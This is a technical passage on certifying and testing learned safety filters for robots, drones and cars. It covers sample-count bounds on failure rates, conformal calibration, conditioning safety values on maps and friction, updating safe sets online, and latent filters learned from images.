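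*Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as conservative by design and warns that conditions in use may differ from those in training. If the policy performs poorly in unfamiliar states, the only effect is that fewer checks pass, but the certificate no longer holds if the other drone accelerates harder than the bound allows. The certificate also doesn't cover what happens after the overtaking manoeuvre.

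Real drones completed the manoeuvre from all 50 certified starting states that the experimenters sampled. This count excludes a few crashes caused by low batteries and by sunlight interfering with the position-tracking cameras. The model included neither problem, so the crashes don't contradict the proof, but they show that it didn't guarantee the real drones' safety.

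## Bounding the failure rate by sampling and testing

Proving safety over a whole region becomes too slow beyond about eight state variables, and the quicker runtime checks don't prove safety. Simulated runs can still bound the failure rate, because the number of runs required doesn't depend on the number of state variables. An engineer draws starting states at random, runs the learned policy from each and counts the failures. The count bounds the failure rate under the tested conditions, but it can't show that the policy never fails.

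### How many clean runs a bound requires

Such a bound has two numbers, a failure rate ε and a confidence 1 − β. The failure rate ε is the highest acceptable probability that a run from a randomly drawn start ends in failure. β is the largest allowed probability that a policy with a failure rate above ε passes the test by luck.

Suppose the policy really fails at a rate above ε. Each independent run then succeeds with a probability below 1 − ε, so N runs all succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep this at or below β, the engineer needs

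N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, this gives 6.908/0.01005 = 687.3, so 688 runs without a failure support the claim.

| Failure rate ε | Clean runs for 99.9% confidence | Expected failures in 1,000 deployments at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 100 |
| 1% | 688 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 69,075 | 0.1 |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of runs. But even with high confidence in the bound, a controller that fails 1% of the time would fail ten times on average in 1,000 deployments, and the chance of no failures would be about 1 in 23,000.

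The 688-run calculation holds only if no run fails. A test that tolerates one failure needs 920 runs for the same 1% bound. The engineer has to choose between the two tests before the runs begin, because stopping at 688 if all are clean and otherwise continuing to 920 gives a bad policy two chances to pass.

### Raising the threshold until a batch is clean

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, used this kind of sampling to correct safety values learned by DeepReach. Their method belongs to scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many states with the same condition on a random sample:

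1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the current threshold. In the first round there is no threshold, so any state can be drawn.
2. Simulate the learned policy from each state.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed starts and return to step 1 with new states.
4. If no run fails, stop. The states above the threshold form the corrected safe set.

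The procedure usually stopped after three or four rounds. Lin and Bansal chose ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, and used a slightly looser formula than the one above to set the batch size at 75,683 runs. Each new batch gives an inadequate threshold another chance to pass, so β should strictly be multiplied by the number of batches, although this makes no practical difference when β is so small.

The first test used a deliberately undertrained network and a car with three state variables that had to avoid a round obstacle. The threshold rose to 0.37 m, more than the obstacle's 0.25 m radius. Of a million new starts from the corrected set, three led to a failure.

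The correction removed much of the learned safe set because the network's errors clustered around one heading, while the threshold applied to every heading. To remove less, Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict how badly each starting state would fail, used it to sort the states into ten groups, and found a threshold for each group. This enlarged the recovered safe set by 35%. A fully trained network needed almost no correction. For three cars avoiding one another, a system with nine variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

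### Accepting a few failures

The 2022 method discards every state that scores no higher than the worst outlier. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, the same two researchers allow k failures among N runs and account for them in the bound:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

The left side is the probability that a policy with failure rate ε fails at most k times in N runs. For k = 0, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. In the three-car system, accepting a failure rate of 0.026% instead of 0.001% raised the certified share of the state space from 56% to 81%. In one test of this system, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, or 0.020%, which gave an upper bound of 0.021% on the failure rate at 90% confidence.

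Lin and Bansal derived the same inequality from conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds the errors of any predictor. Each test start receives a score, here based on the smallest margin in its run, and the ranking of the scores gives a bound for a new start. The new start and the test starts must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. Lin and Bansal prove that the common "split" form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimisation, so neither gives a stronger guarantee.

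Neither method improves a poor value function. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no threshold achieved a failure rate of 0.01%. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates a thousand times more heavily than underestimates, and could certify 19% of the state space.

### Testing the filter instead of the fallback

Lin and Bansal test the learned policy from random starting states. But a filter switches to that policy just before the machine leaves the learned safe set, and errors in the learned value matter most there.

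The braking car shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a network overstates the safety value by 10 cm everywhere, and the test draws distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. Full braking fails from only about 0.1% of the starts that the network classifies as safe. Suppose the same network is then used in a filter that checks the next state ten times a second, and the task policy always coasts. The filter keeps allowing short stretches of coasting until the learned value is almost zero, when the true value is already negative. The car hits the wall on every approach, although at no more than about 1.3 m/s.

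Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar effect. Their barrier filter predicts the next state with a model fitted to recorded data, and adds a margin for the model's errors. They set the margin to cover 95% of the errors made under the policy that collected the data. Under policies trained later, coverage fell as low as 3%, because those policies chose actions that were rare in the data. Collecting data with larger random variations in the actions restored coverage to 88–96% on the drone tasks.

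They therefore test the complete system, with the task policy and filter fixed. They list several margins from largest to smallest before testing, then run 300 new episodes with each, stopping at the first margin that fails and deploying the last one that passed. A margin passes if at most eight episodes are unsafe, which bounds its failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence. A longer list doesn't weaken the confidence, because a margin with a failure rate above 5% can be deployed only if the first such margin passes its test. The guarantee needs no assumption about the accuracy of the model.

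Of the 80 trained policies, 68 passed with at least one margin, and none of these failed in more than 5% of 200 further episodes. A larger margin isn't always safer, though. On a cart balancing a pole, the largest margin made the filter's constraints incompatible, so every policy failed at the first test. Kushwaha and Biron had to write a second list of margins after seeing that result, which doubled the whole procedure's possible error from 5% to 10%.

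### Calibrating the switch and combining several networks

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold at which the filter switches to the fallback. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, did this in a simulation with ten state variables, where a car overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches from the opposite direction. They trained five value functions and fallbacks with the same settings but different random starting weights.

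For calibration, one random state was picked from each recorded filtered run, and the learned fallback was simulated from there. This gave 10,000 comparisons between the learned value and the value the fallback achieved. The threshold was set so that the network's overestimate would exceed it in at most 6% of cases. The filter passes a task action only if the predicted next state scores above the threshold.

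The five networks can also work as an ensemble, which passes the task action if any network scores the next state above its own threshold. Otherwise, the ensemble uses the fallback whose network has the largest score minus threshold. One version repeats this choice at every step, while the other keeps the same fallback until it returns control to the task policy. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

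| Filter | Threshold | Runs with a collision or road departure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46 |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8 |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22 |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4 |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6 |
| Ensemble, new choice at every step | – | 4 |
| Ensemble, fallback kept | – | 6 |

The best single network failed once in 50 runs and the better ensemble failed twice, a difference too small to show which has the lower failure rate. With two failures in 50, the true failure rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The ensemble's advantage is that it does about as well as its best member without anyone having to identify that member first.

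The 6% limit on how often an adjusted value is too high applies to each network, not to the ensemble. The ensemble uses the highest of the five values, so its error rate could in principle reach 30%.

Network 2 had the highest threshold and the most failures. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its caution caused the failures, because the fallback took over far from any danger, in states it had rarely encountered in training. Changing the threshold also changes which states the car visits, so the calibration states are no longer exchangeable with the states visited in use. A second phase addresses this by running the finished filter from new random starts and applying the binomial bound to whole runs.

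Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, instead adjust the threshold while the machine runs. After each step, the filter compares its last prediction with a new estimate based on the latest observation, and becomes more cautious if it has often been too optimistic. This doesn't require exchangeable states, but it only guarantees that the long-run share of excessive errors approaches a chosen target, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft guarantee. With a target and starting value of 10% and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the share could still be 9.5 percentage points above the target after 200 steps. The method also measures errors against the network's own later estimates, not real failures.

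### What a sampled bound covers

A failure-rate bound obtained by sampling applies to initial states drawn from the tested distribution, in the same simulator and with the same disturbances. Changing any of these can raise the failure rate, even though the original calculation was correct.

The bound is an average over starts, so it can hide a dangerous region. If 1% of the test starts lie on an icy bend, a car that crashes every time on that bend but nowhere else still meets a 1% bound. Kushwaha and Biron tested drone policies in episodes that each used one of six conditions at random, such as normal flight, a delayed action or a drone 5% heavier than the model. On the three-dimensional tasks, the certified margins reduced unsafe episodes from 19.3% to 1.0% overall. But up to 16% of the episodes with the heavier drone remained unsafe, and that rate is the relevant one for an operator whose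 drone always carries a heavy camera.

A separate bound for each region avoids this problem if the engineer can identify the regions. Supporting a 1% bound on the failure rate in each of ten regions, with 99.9% confidence that all ten bounds hold, takes 917 runs per region without a failure. This is much harder with many state variables, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables the engineer divides.

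The simulator matters as much as the starting states. When the margins were set for the normal drone, the heavier drone broke its altitude limit in every three-dimensional episode. Replacing the filter's fitted model with the exact equations for the normal drone made no difference. The motors could vary thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the available correction.

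Testing with random disturbances gives little information about safety under deliberate or persistent ones. Suppose the car is 32 m from the wall at 20 m/s and may lose up to 2 m/s² of braking. If the loss varies at random from step to step, a test could easily produce 69,000 runs without a crash. If the loss stays at 2 m/s² throughout, the car hits the wall every time. The 0.01% bound is correct for the random losses, but it doesn't apply to losses chosen by an adversary. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work in both papers.

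### A test plan for the complete system

A useful test fixes the task policy, filter and thresholds first, since any later change requires new runs. It also fixes the number of runs and the pass mark. The failure rate in deployment comes from starts drawn as the machine will meet them, but four further measures show why a filter fails and what its safety costs:

1. **Safe starts.** Include states from which recovery is certainly possible. A failure from such a state is the filter's fault, whereas a failure from an unchecked state may have been unavoidable.
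2. **Starts near the boundary.** Take these from the moments in earlier runs when the filter overrode the task policy, and report them separately.
3. **Adversarial disturbances.** Train a new adversary against the finished filter.
4. **Failures and interventions together.** Report how often the filter overrides the task policy and how much of the task the machine completes.

Finding safe starts is simple when an exact solution exists. For larger systems, an engineer can use states that pass a check backed by a proof, such as the ISAACS error sets. Standard benchmarks don't always provide safe starts. Kushwaha and Biron found that Safe-Control-Gym, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, did not apply the starting ranges they had set for the drones. Its default ranges put about a third of the starts in two dimensions and two thirds of the starts in three dimensions outside the angle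 limit.

Tests that start near the boundary would reveal the error in the network that overstates the car's value by 10 cm. Runs from random starts fail about once in a thousand, but runs from starts with a learned value between 0 and 20 cm fail about half the time. The second rate doesn't predict how often the car will crash in use, so pooling the two groups would make both results meaningless.

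Testing the finished filter against an adversary trained against it can completely change the conclusion about its safety, as it did for the gameplay filter. But if the adversary never makes the filter fail, it may be too weak to expose the filter's failures.

Interventions matter because a controller can prevent failures by keeping the system from doing its task. On a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, Kushwaha and Biron's certified margins reduced unsafe episodes from 80% to 0.1%, but the average task reward fell from 2,546 to 318 because the robot mostly moved slowly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) reports both accepted hazards and rejected safe actions for filters that work on a learned summary of the state. With the target for accepted hazards set at 2%, one filter typically rejected 26 to 34% of safe actions, while another, using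 a summary designed for safety, rejected 14 to 18%.

The failure count should also include violations of limits that the filter doesn't enforce. In one of Kushwaha and Biron's drone tasks, the drone didn't break the altitude limit that the filter enforced in any episode, but it broke some other limit in 12.6% of time steps.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation already has a published standard for systems of this kind, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It describes runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The aircraft can use a function that was not developed to traditional aerospace standards if other components keep its behaviour within safe boundaries. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose affiliations include the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain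 the reasoning behind the revision. They discuss a draft whose title covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, while the published title covers aircraft systems in general.

The standard includes requirements for choosing the safe boundaries and for establishing how much the assurance system covers. According to ASTM, the runtime components must themselves meet the level of design assurance required by a safety assessment.

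This suits a learned task policy under a conventional filter. It is less helpful when the safety value and the fallback are also neural networks, because the assurance system then contains the complex function it is supposed to guard against. A 1% failure bound from sampling is weak evidence that such a component is safe. Showing even a one-in-a-million failure rate at 99.9% confidence would take 6.9 million runs without a failure, and errors in the simulator could still make the result wrong. Designs in which a network only proposes a plan and a conventional check accepts or rejects it better fit the standard's separation of the complex function from the assurance system.

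### What independent comparisons found

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three types of filter that rely on a proven safe set instead of a learned value. The first replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the second changes it to the nearest safe action, and the third lets the learner choose only from safe actions. They tested the filters on a pendulum and a drone moving in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each.

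No filtered learner violated a safety limit, even during training, while the unfiltered learners still did after their performance had levelled off. Replacing unsafe actions gave the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Moving to the nearest safe action often left the system at the edge of the safe set, where small numerical errors could leave the optimisation without a solution.

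These tests used random disturbances, so the runs alone would be weak evidence, but the proof covers every disturbance within the bound. The systems had only two and six state variables. Krasowski and colleagues note that, for larger systems, it takes too much computation to convert the safe set into the form their check requires.

Kushwaha and Biron tested filters without such a proof, and their results are more mixed. On six cart-pole and drone tasks, their main method never violated a limit that its filter protected, while a learner with an adaptive penalty for violations violated limits in up to 9.6% of episodes on the cart-pole tasks. But when a robot had to run along a narrow corridor, the filtered learner was unsafe in 26% of episodes and the adaptive-penalty learner in 16%. The robot had to turn before it could push away from a wall, and the filter checked only one step ahead. A larger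 margin didn't help, because the robot still couldn't meet the filter's constraints in a single step.

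## Moving the controller to new environments and changed dynamics

A safety value depends on the failure set and the equations of motion, so a change in either can invalidate it. Suppose an engineer trains a network for a car approaching a wall at the 100 m mark of a road, with the car's position and speed as inputs. If someone moves the wall to the 90 m mark, the network's value for V is 10 m too high at every state on the approach. This new environment changes only the failure set. If the wall stays where it was and a heavy load weakens the braking, only the dynamics change. Even a formal proof for the original wall and brakes does not cover either case.

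A safe set remains valid after some changes. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* uses the fact that lowering the margin can never raise the safety value. A set computed with an extra obstacle therefore stays safe when that obstacle disappears, although it is smaller than necessary. A set computed for a given disturbance bound also covers every machine whose motion stays within that bound. Most other changes require a new safety value, which usually takes too long to compute while the machine is running.

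Computing one value per obstacle in advance and taking the smallest misses some unsafe states, as does solving the three-vehicle game pair by pair. A robot may be able to avoid either of two obstacles but not both. In the same paper's tests, combining exact single-obstacle values misclassified states in every setting with several obstacles, and the robot collided in 1.3% of runs among dead ends.

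### Conditioning the safety value on a map

A network can instead take a description of the surroundings as an extra input and learn from many solved scenes. Derajić develops several methods of this kind for robot navigation. The simplest was tested on a robot that always drives at 0.5 m/s and turns at up to 0.25 rad/s, so its tightest turn has a radius of 2 m. The offline steps are:

1. Record 2,500 local maps, each 6 m square, at random places in a simulated warehouse. Rotate and mirror them to get 20,000.
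2. Solve the reachability problem for each map on a grid.
3. Train a large network that reads a map and outputs the 3,601 weights of a small network. The small network takes the robot's state and returns V for that map.

Online, the robot repeats three steps ten times a second:

1. Build a map from the lidar and compute the distance from each cell to the nearest obstacle.
2. Run the large network once, which takes about 2 ms. The grid solver needs about a second.
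3. Plan a short path that stays clear of the mapped obstacles and ends in a state where the small network gives V ≥ 0.

The last condition is needed because a half-second plan covers only 25 cm, while a robot heading straight for a wide wall must start turning 2 m away from it.

Derajić trained the networks only on the warehouse, then tested them in a simulated house. The learned condition still raised success rates there, though results dropped modestly from those in the warehouse. Across both environments, the gain over the best alternative reached 52 percentage points at the shortest planning horizon. A real delivery robot then used the same network, without further training, in ten obstacle layouts. The table shows how often it reached the goal without a collision.

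| Rule for the planned path | 0.5 s plan (%) | 1 s plan (%) | 2 s plan (%) | 3 s plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of obstacles | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Also limit how fast the distance may shrink | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Stay clear and end in the learned safe set | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With ten layouts, the gap at half a second is convincing, but the gap at three seconds is a single run.

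### What the architecture guarantees and what was only measured

The small network in this first method could output any value, even a positive one inside an obstacle. Derajić's later methods prevent this by writing the learned value as

V(x) = g(x) − r(x), with r(x) ≥ 0

The margin g comes directly from the map, and the network learns only the correction r, which for the braking car would be the stopping distance. Since r cannot be negative, V is negative inside every mapped obstacle, however badly the network is trained.

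This guarantee covers only states that are already failures. At 24 m and 20 m/s, the correct r is 25 m. A network that outputs 23 m gives V = +1 m and marks the state as safe, although the car can no longer stop in time. The guarantee also doesn't cover obstacles missing from the map. For moving obstacles, Derajić computes g from positions predicted by assuming constant velocity, so a pedestrian who turns may walk into a region that the network could mark as safe without violating the guarantee.

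The remaining evidence is empirical. Compared with the exact solution, the first method wrongly marked 1.6% of all grid states as safe on held-out maps. That figure is weak evidence of transfer, because the held-out maps could include rotated or mirrored copies of training maps. The unseen house is a better test, but it measures the success of the whole planner rather than the accuracy of V.

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* tested several designs more harshly by retraining them on scenes with round obstacles and comparing them with exact solutions. Two were Derajić's map-conditioned barrier, which uses the correction r, and the lidar-conditioned filter for four-legged robots from *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024). Both produced false-safe states in every scene, and their collision rates reached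 2.7% and 1.1%, respectively. The retrained versions differ from the originals, and Derajić's design had to work with converted inputs, so these rates don't carry over to the original robots. But they show that excluding the obstacles themselves can still allow many errors around them.

### Using only the obstacles that can matter

The number of possible scenes is unlimited, so no training set can cover them all. The same paper reduces the problem by capping the margin at a constant δ, which leaves the safe set unchanged. If the robot's top speed is v and the horizon is T, an obstacle farther away than vT + δ cannot come within δ of the robot in that time, so it cannot affect the capped value. At 1 m/s, with a two-second horizon and a cap of 0.5 m, the network needs only the obstacles within 2.5 m as input.

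The network accepts up to six obstacles and merges pairs into larger ones when there are more, which can only lower the true safety value. Training enlarges the safe set while penalising violations of the subsolution condition. It searches for the worst violations among all arrangements of six obstacles instead of relying on random scenes.

In nine settings with at most six obstacles in range, the method had no collisions and no false-safe states beyond the grid's tolerance. One of these settings had 6.5 times the area of the training scenes, and the network still recovered 98% of the true safe set. The method failed only in three crowded settings that required merging obstacles. Merging is safe when the value function is exact, but the merged obstacles can be larger than any in the network's training data.

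In tests of a ten-variable quadrotor among dense obstacles, merged obstacles exceeded the training range in 59% of cases. The network then recovered only 79% of a reference safe set, and 0.16% of runs ended in a collision. A network that took room coordinates as input recovered 99% of the set, but 0.60% of its runs ended in a collision. The paper does not claim that its method is formally sound, because training only encourages the subsolution condition.

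### Making friction and actuator limits inputs

The network can take changed dynamics as input in the same way. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, treat each uncertain parameter as an additional state variable whose rate of change is zero. DeepReach can then train one value function for the whole range of parameter values. For the Air3D pursuit game with one extra parameter, training took 75 minutes, barely longer than without the parameter.

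Borquez and colleagues simulated an engine failure that cut the evader's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 rad/s, which made its current state unsafe. With a filter that switched to the value function for the weaker engine, the evader took evasive action at once, held out until the engine recovered, and narrowly escaped. With a filter that kept the original value function, the evader continued towards its goal, the filter intervened too late, and the vehicles collided. The escape depended on the engine's recovery, since the new value function had correctly shown that the pursuer could otherwise force a collision. The paper gives no formal guarantee for the learned sets.

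A value computed with a zero rate of change is correct only if the parameter stays constant from now on. The filter that switched values with the measured wind failed for this reason when the drone descended.

Lin and colleagues condition their filter on a disturbance bound estimated from the robot's recent motion. They model only a simplified robot that follows speed and turning commands, and count everything else as disturbance, including slipping feet and tracking errors in the walking controller. One filter can therefore serve several walking controllers. But when a robot steps from carpet onto ice, its recent motion was all on carpet, so the estimated bound may be too small for its first steps on the ice.

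Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, address new environments and changed dynamics together. Their network for an eight-variable car takes as inputs the track boundaries ahead, the friction coefficient and the size of the disturbance. They trained it on 27 racing circuits and tested it on 11 other tracks, at friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The car left the track in every run without a filter, and in none when the filter was set to the correct friction. A filter trained only for a friction coefficient of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in 43 to 53% of runs at 1.2 and above.

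The result depends on knowing the friction. Sahin and colleagues also gave the filter wrong values, with 30 runs for each combination:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40 |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43 |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17 |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73 |

Errors of up to about 0.1 caused no failures, although 30 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%. Assuming too little grip is dangerous, even though a car with more grip can recover from more states. A steering angle chosen for a slippery road turns the car harder on a grippy one, so the car doesn't follow the path that the filter predicted. A pessimistic parameter is safe only if the disturbance bound also covers the true motion.

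A professional driver tried to drive a full-size car out of the marked corridor while the filter assumed friction values from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface measured at 0.92. The car's centre stayed inside the corridor in every session. The experiment did not test assumed friction values of 0.72 and 1.12, where failures first appeared in simulation. Sahin and colleagues call their learned value uncertified.

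### Updating the safe set while learning the model

If nobody knows the parameter, the machine can start with a cautious range and narrow it as data arrives. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, use reinforcement learning to train a fallback that takes the parameter estimate as an input. At each step, the filter simulates this fallback once for every parameter value in the current range P and takes the smallest margin:

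V_P(x) = min over p in P of the smallest margin reached by the fallback under p

The fallback takes over when V_P drops below a threshold. After each step, the robot updates the range by Bayesian linear regression on the observed motion.

By their theorem, V_P never exceeds the true safety value over the simulated horizon if P is a finite set that contains the true parameter and the simulation otherwise matches the real motion. A poor fallback only lowers V_P. In the tests, however, P covered about 95% of the estimated probability, so it could exclude the true parameter, and there was random noise that the theorem does not account for.

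It is important to simulate the same fallback under every parameter. Sahin and colleagues tried a cautious variant that takes the smallest learned V over a 10% band of friction values. This shows that some policy is safe at each friction, but not that a single policy is safe at all of them, since a car might need to steer gently at one friction and sharply at another. The variant had no failures in their tests, but the argument behind Shih and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it.

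In one of Shih and colleagues' examples, a car moved at 2.0 m/s, but its speed was initially estimated at 1.8 m/s. A safety filter that relied on this estimate let the car hit an obstacle, while one that kept the initial range of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s was safe but swerved so early that the car missed its goal. Updating the range avoided both outcomes. The table shows results from larger tests with an uncertain mass, which ran each system from 200 difficult starts.

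| System | State variables | Runs without a collision, fixed estimate (%) | Runs without a collision, updated range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85 | 99.5 |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5 | 87 |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85 | 95 |

The two filters performed about equally well from random starts because the systems seldom came near an obstacle. The undamped three-link arm still failed in most difficult runs. Shih and colleagues explain that damping makes a good fallback easier to learn, which suggests that the main problem was the weak fallback rather than the uncertain mass. Each update took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, during which the machine keeps moving.

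### What must hold at the moment of an update

Replacing one safety value with another preserves safety only if the current state is recoverable under the new one:

V_new(x) ≥ 0 at the moment of the switch

The old filter cannot ensure this, because it keeps the machine inside the old safe set. Whether the condition holds depends largely on the direction of the change. Suppose the car's braking lies somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the filter keeps the car at least 33.3 m from the wall. If new data narrows the range to between 7 and 8 m/s², the required distance drops to 28.6 m, and the car is already inside the larger safe set. Now suppose the filter uses the narrower range and the car is 30 m from the wall, but the brakes deliver only 6 m/s². The new value is then −3.3 m, and no update can prevent the collision.

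The same holds for maps. If the robot treats all unseen space as occupied, new observations of a static scene only remove obstacles, so the true safe set can only grow. Derajić describes an earlier grid-based method that does this, whose updates take a second on average. If the robot treats unseen space as free, each new obstacle shrinks the set, so the sensors must detect obstacles while the robot can still avoid them. A car that needs 25 m to stop and receives a new map every tenth of a second must see at least 27 m ahead if it can travel 2 m between maps. Derajić notes that detecting obstacles this early still isn't sufficient, because avoiding the new obstacle may conflict with avoiding an old one. For example, a robot may be swerving left around a pillar when a wall appears on its left.

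People near a robot can also force its safety constraints to tighten. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) bases the region that a person might reach on the robot's confidence in its model of that person. When the person does something unexpected, confidence falls and the region grows, and it may then include the robot's current position.

### Signs that a transfer has failed

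A sharp rise in overrides suggests that the filter's assumptions are too pessimistic or that the task policy is in unfamiliar conditions. In Sahin and colleagues' tests on unseen tracks, the filter trained for a friction of 0.92 overrode the task policy in 73% of steps at that friction and in 90% at 2.0, where the car left the track in about half the runs. A filter given the friction intervened less as grip increased. On the real car, override rates on two consecutive drives with the same settings differed by 23 percentage points, so many overrides on one drive are weak evidence of either problem.

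Optimistic assumptions instead make the filter intervene less often. It intervened in 60% of steps when the assumed friction was far too high, compared with 92% when the assumed friction was far too low. The overrides also come too late, as shown by how close the machine gets to failure afterwards. An operator who watches only the override rate could mistake the lower rate for an improvement.

Comparing predictions with measurements is more direct. While the fallback acts, an exact V should never fall. If the braking car's filter assumes 8 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the computed V falls at a quarter of the car's speed, or 5 m/s at 20 m/s. This drop is easy to measure, but it appears only once the car brakes. If the filter first brakes at 20 m/s, 26 m from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Testing the brakes for 0.1 s at 40 m would lower the computed V by 0.5 m,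 revealing the fault while the car still has 6.7 m more than it needs to stop.

A filter can also check its inputs. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* flags obstacle arrangements outside the trained range before the robot acts on them. This check does not detect errors on arrangements within that range.

### Responses that keep the guarantee

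Falling back to a smaller proven set keeps the guarantee if the proof covers the new conditions and the machine is already inside that set. For the car that may lose 2 m/s² of braking, the set contains the states with d ≥ v²/12. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the car is outside the set, so it cannot fall back to it. If braking could drop suddenly, the filter must therefore keep the car inside the smaller set beforehand. If the brakes can only weaken gradually, the filter can use a larger set whose bound grows with time, as in the drone's wind model. In a static scene, a robot can also keep a backup plan that stops it within the free space it has already observed.

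Engineers can instead enlarge the disturbance bound and repeat the proof. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) does this when new measurements fall outside the model's predictions. If the old data still represents the system, the new disturbance set must contain the old one, so that the predicted motions cover both old and new measurements. If the system has changed, engineers can give the old data less weight, but the model must still cover all the new data. They then rerun the reachability check to see whether enough margin remains. Because the new bound is estimated from data, it covers future motion only with a certain probability.

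Fine-tuning the network on new data changes its weights, so a proof about the old network no longer applies. The new data covers only the states that the machine visited, and lowering V at those states can raise it elsewhere. Sahin and colleagues fine-tuned one network on data from their test site. On the oval track, the car lapped in 17.9 seconds with this network and in 18.1 seconds with the version trained without that data. It stayed inside the corridor with both, so the small gain in speed came with no evidence of greater safety. A fine-tuned network needs a new proof or new test runs before it can replace the old one. Until then, ConDR's built-in margin may absorb a small mismatch.

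## Learning the state and the failure from images or text

Exact solvers, DeepReach and ISAACS all need a list of state variables and a formula for the margin. Neither is available when a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, because whether the sweets spill depends on how the bag folds and where they lie inside it, and nobody can write a short equation for either. A spill is still easy for anyone to see in a picture. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such judgements to build a latent safety filter, which learns the state, the dynamics and the failure set from recorded images.

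### How a latent safety filter works

Three steps happen offline and the fourth online:

1. Record camera images and actions, and train a world model on them. Its encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers z, the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for failures and positive otherwise. It takes the place of the margin.
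3. Train a safety value V(z) and a fallback policy with the discounted safety Bellman equation, using the world model as the simulator. Researchers call these simulated runs the model's imagination.
4. While the robot runs, predict the latent state that the task policy's action would lead to, and apply the usual value check there.

The third step needs no further failures on the real robot, but the recordings must already contain some, because the world model can't predict spills if its data contains none.

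V gives an earlier warning than the classifier. In one run, a robot pushed two blocks so hard that they fell over. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* takes a learned value of the same kind and uses it as a barrier function to make the corrections gradual.

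### Tests against a known answer, in clutter and with an open bag

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. They trained the world model on 2,000 random drives, recorded as overhead images and the car's heading. The comparison filter used the same reinforcement learning method but received the car's true position. They tested both filters on 250 starting states from which the exact solution avoids the obstacle.

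| Filter's input | Unsafe states called safe (%) | Safe states called unsafe (%) | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 5 | 1 | 246 of 250 |
| Images and heading | 1 | 3 | 240 of 250 |

The image-based filter was nearly as good, but in this task an overhead picture and the car's heading show everything that matters. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape.

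In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch but not topple. The task policy was penalized in training for toppling them but still did so in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Another filter, which estimates the risk of failure instead of the worst margin, was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold cut failures from 28% to 22% but raised unfinished runs from 4% to 70%.

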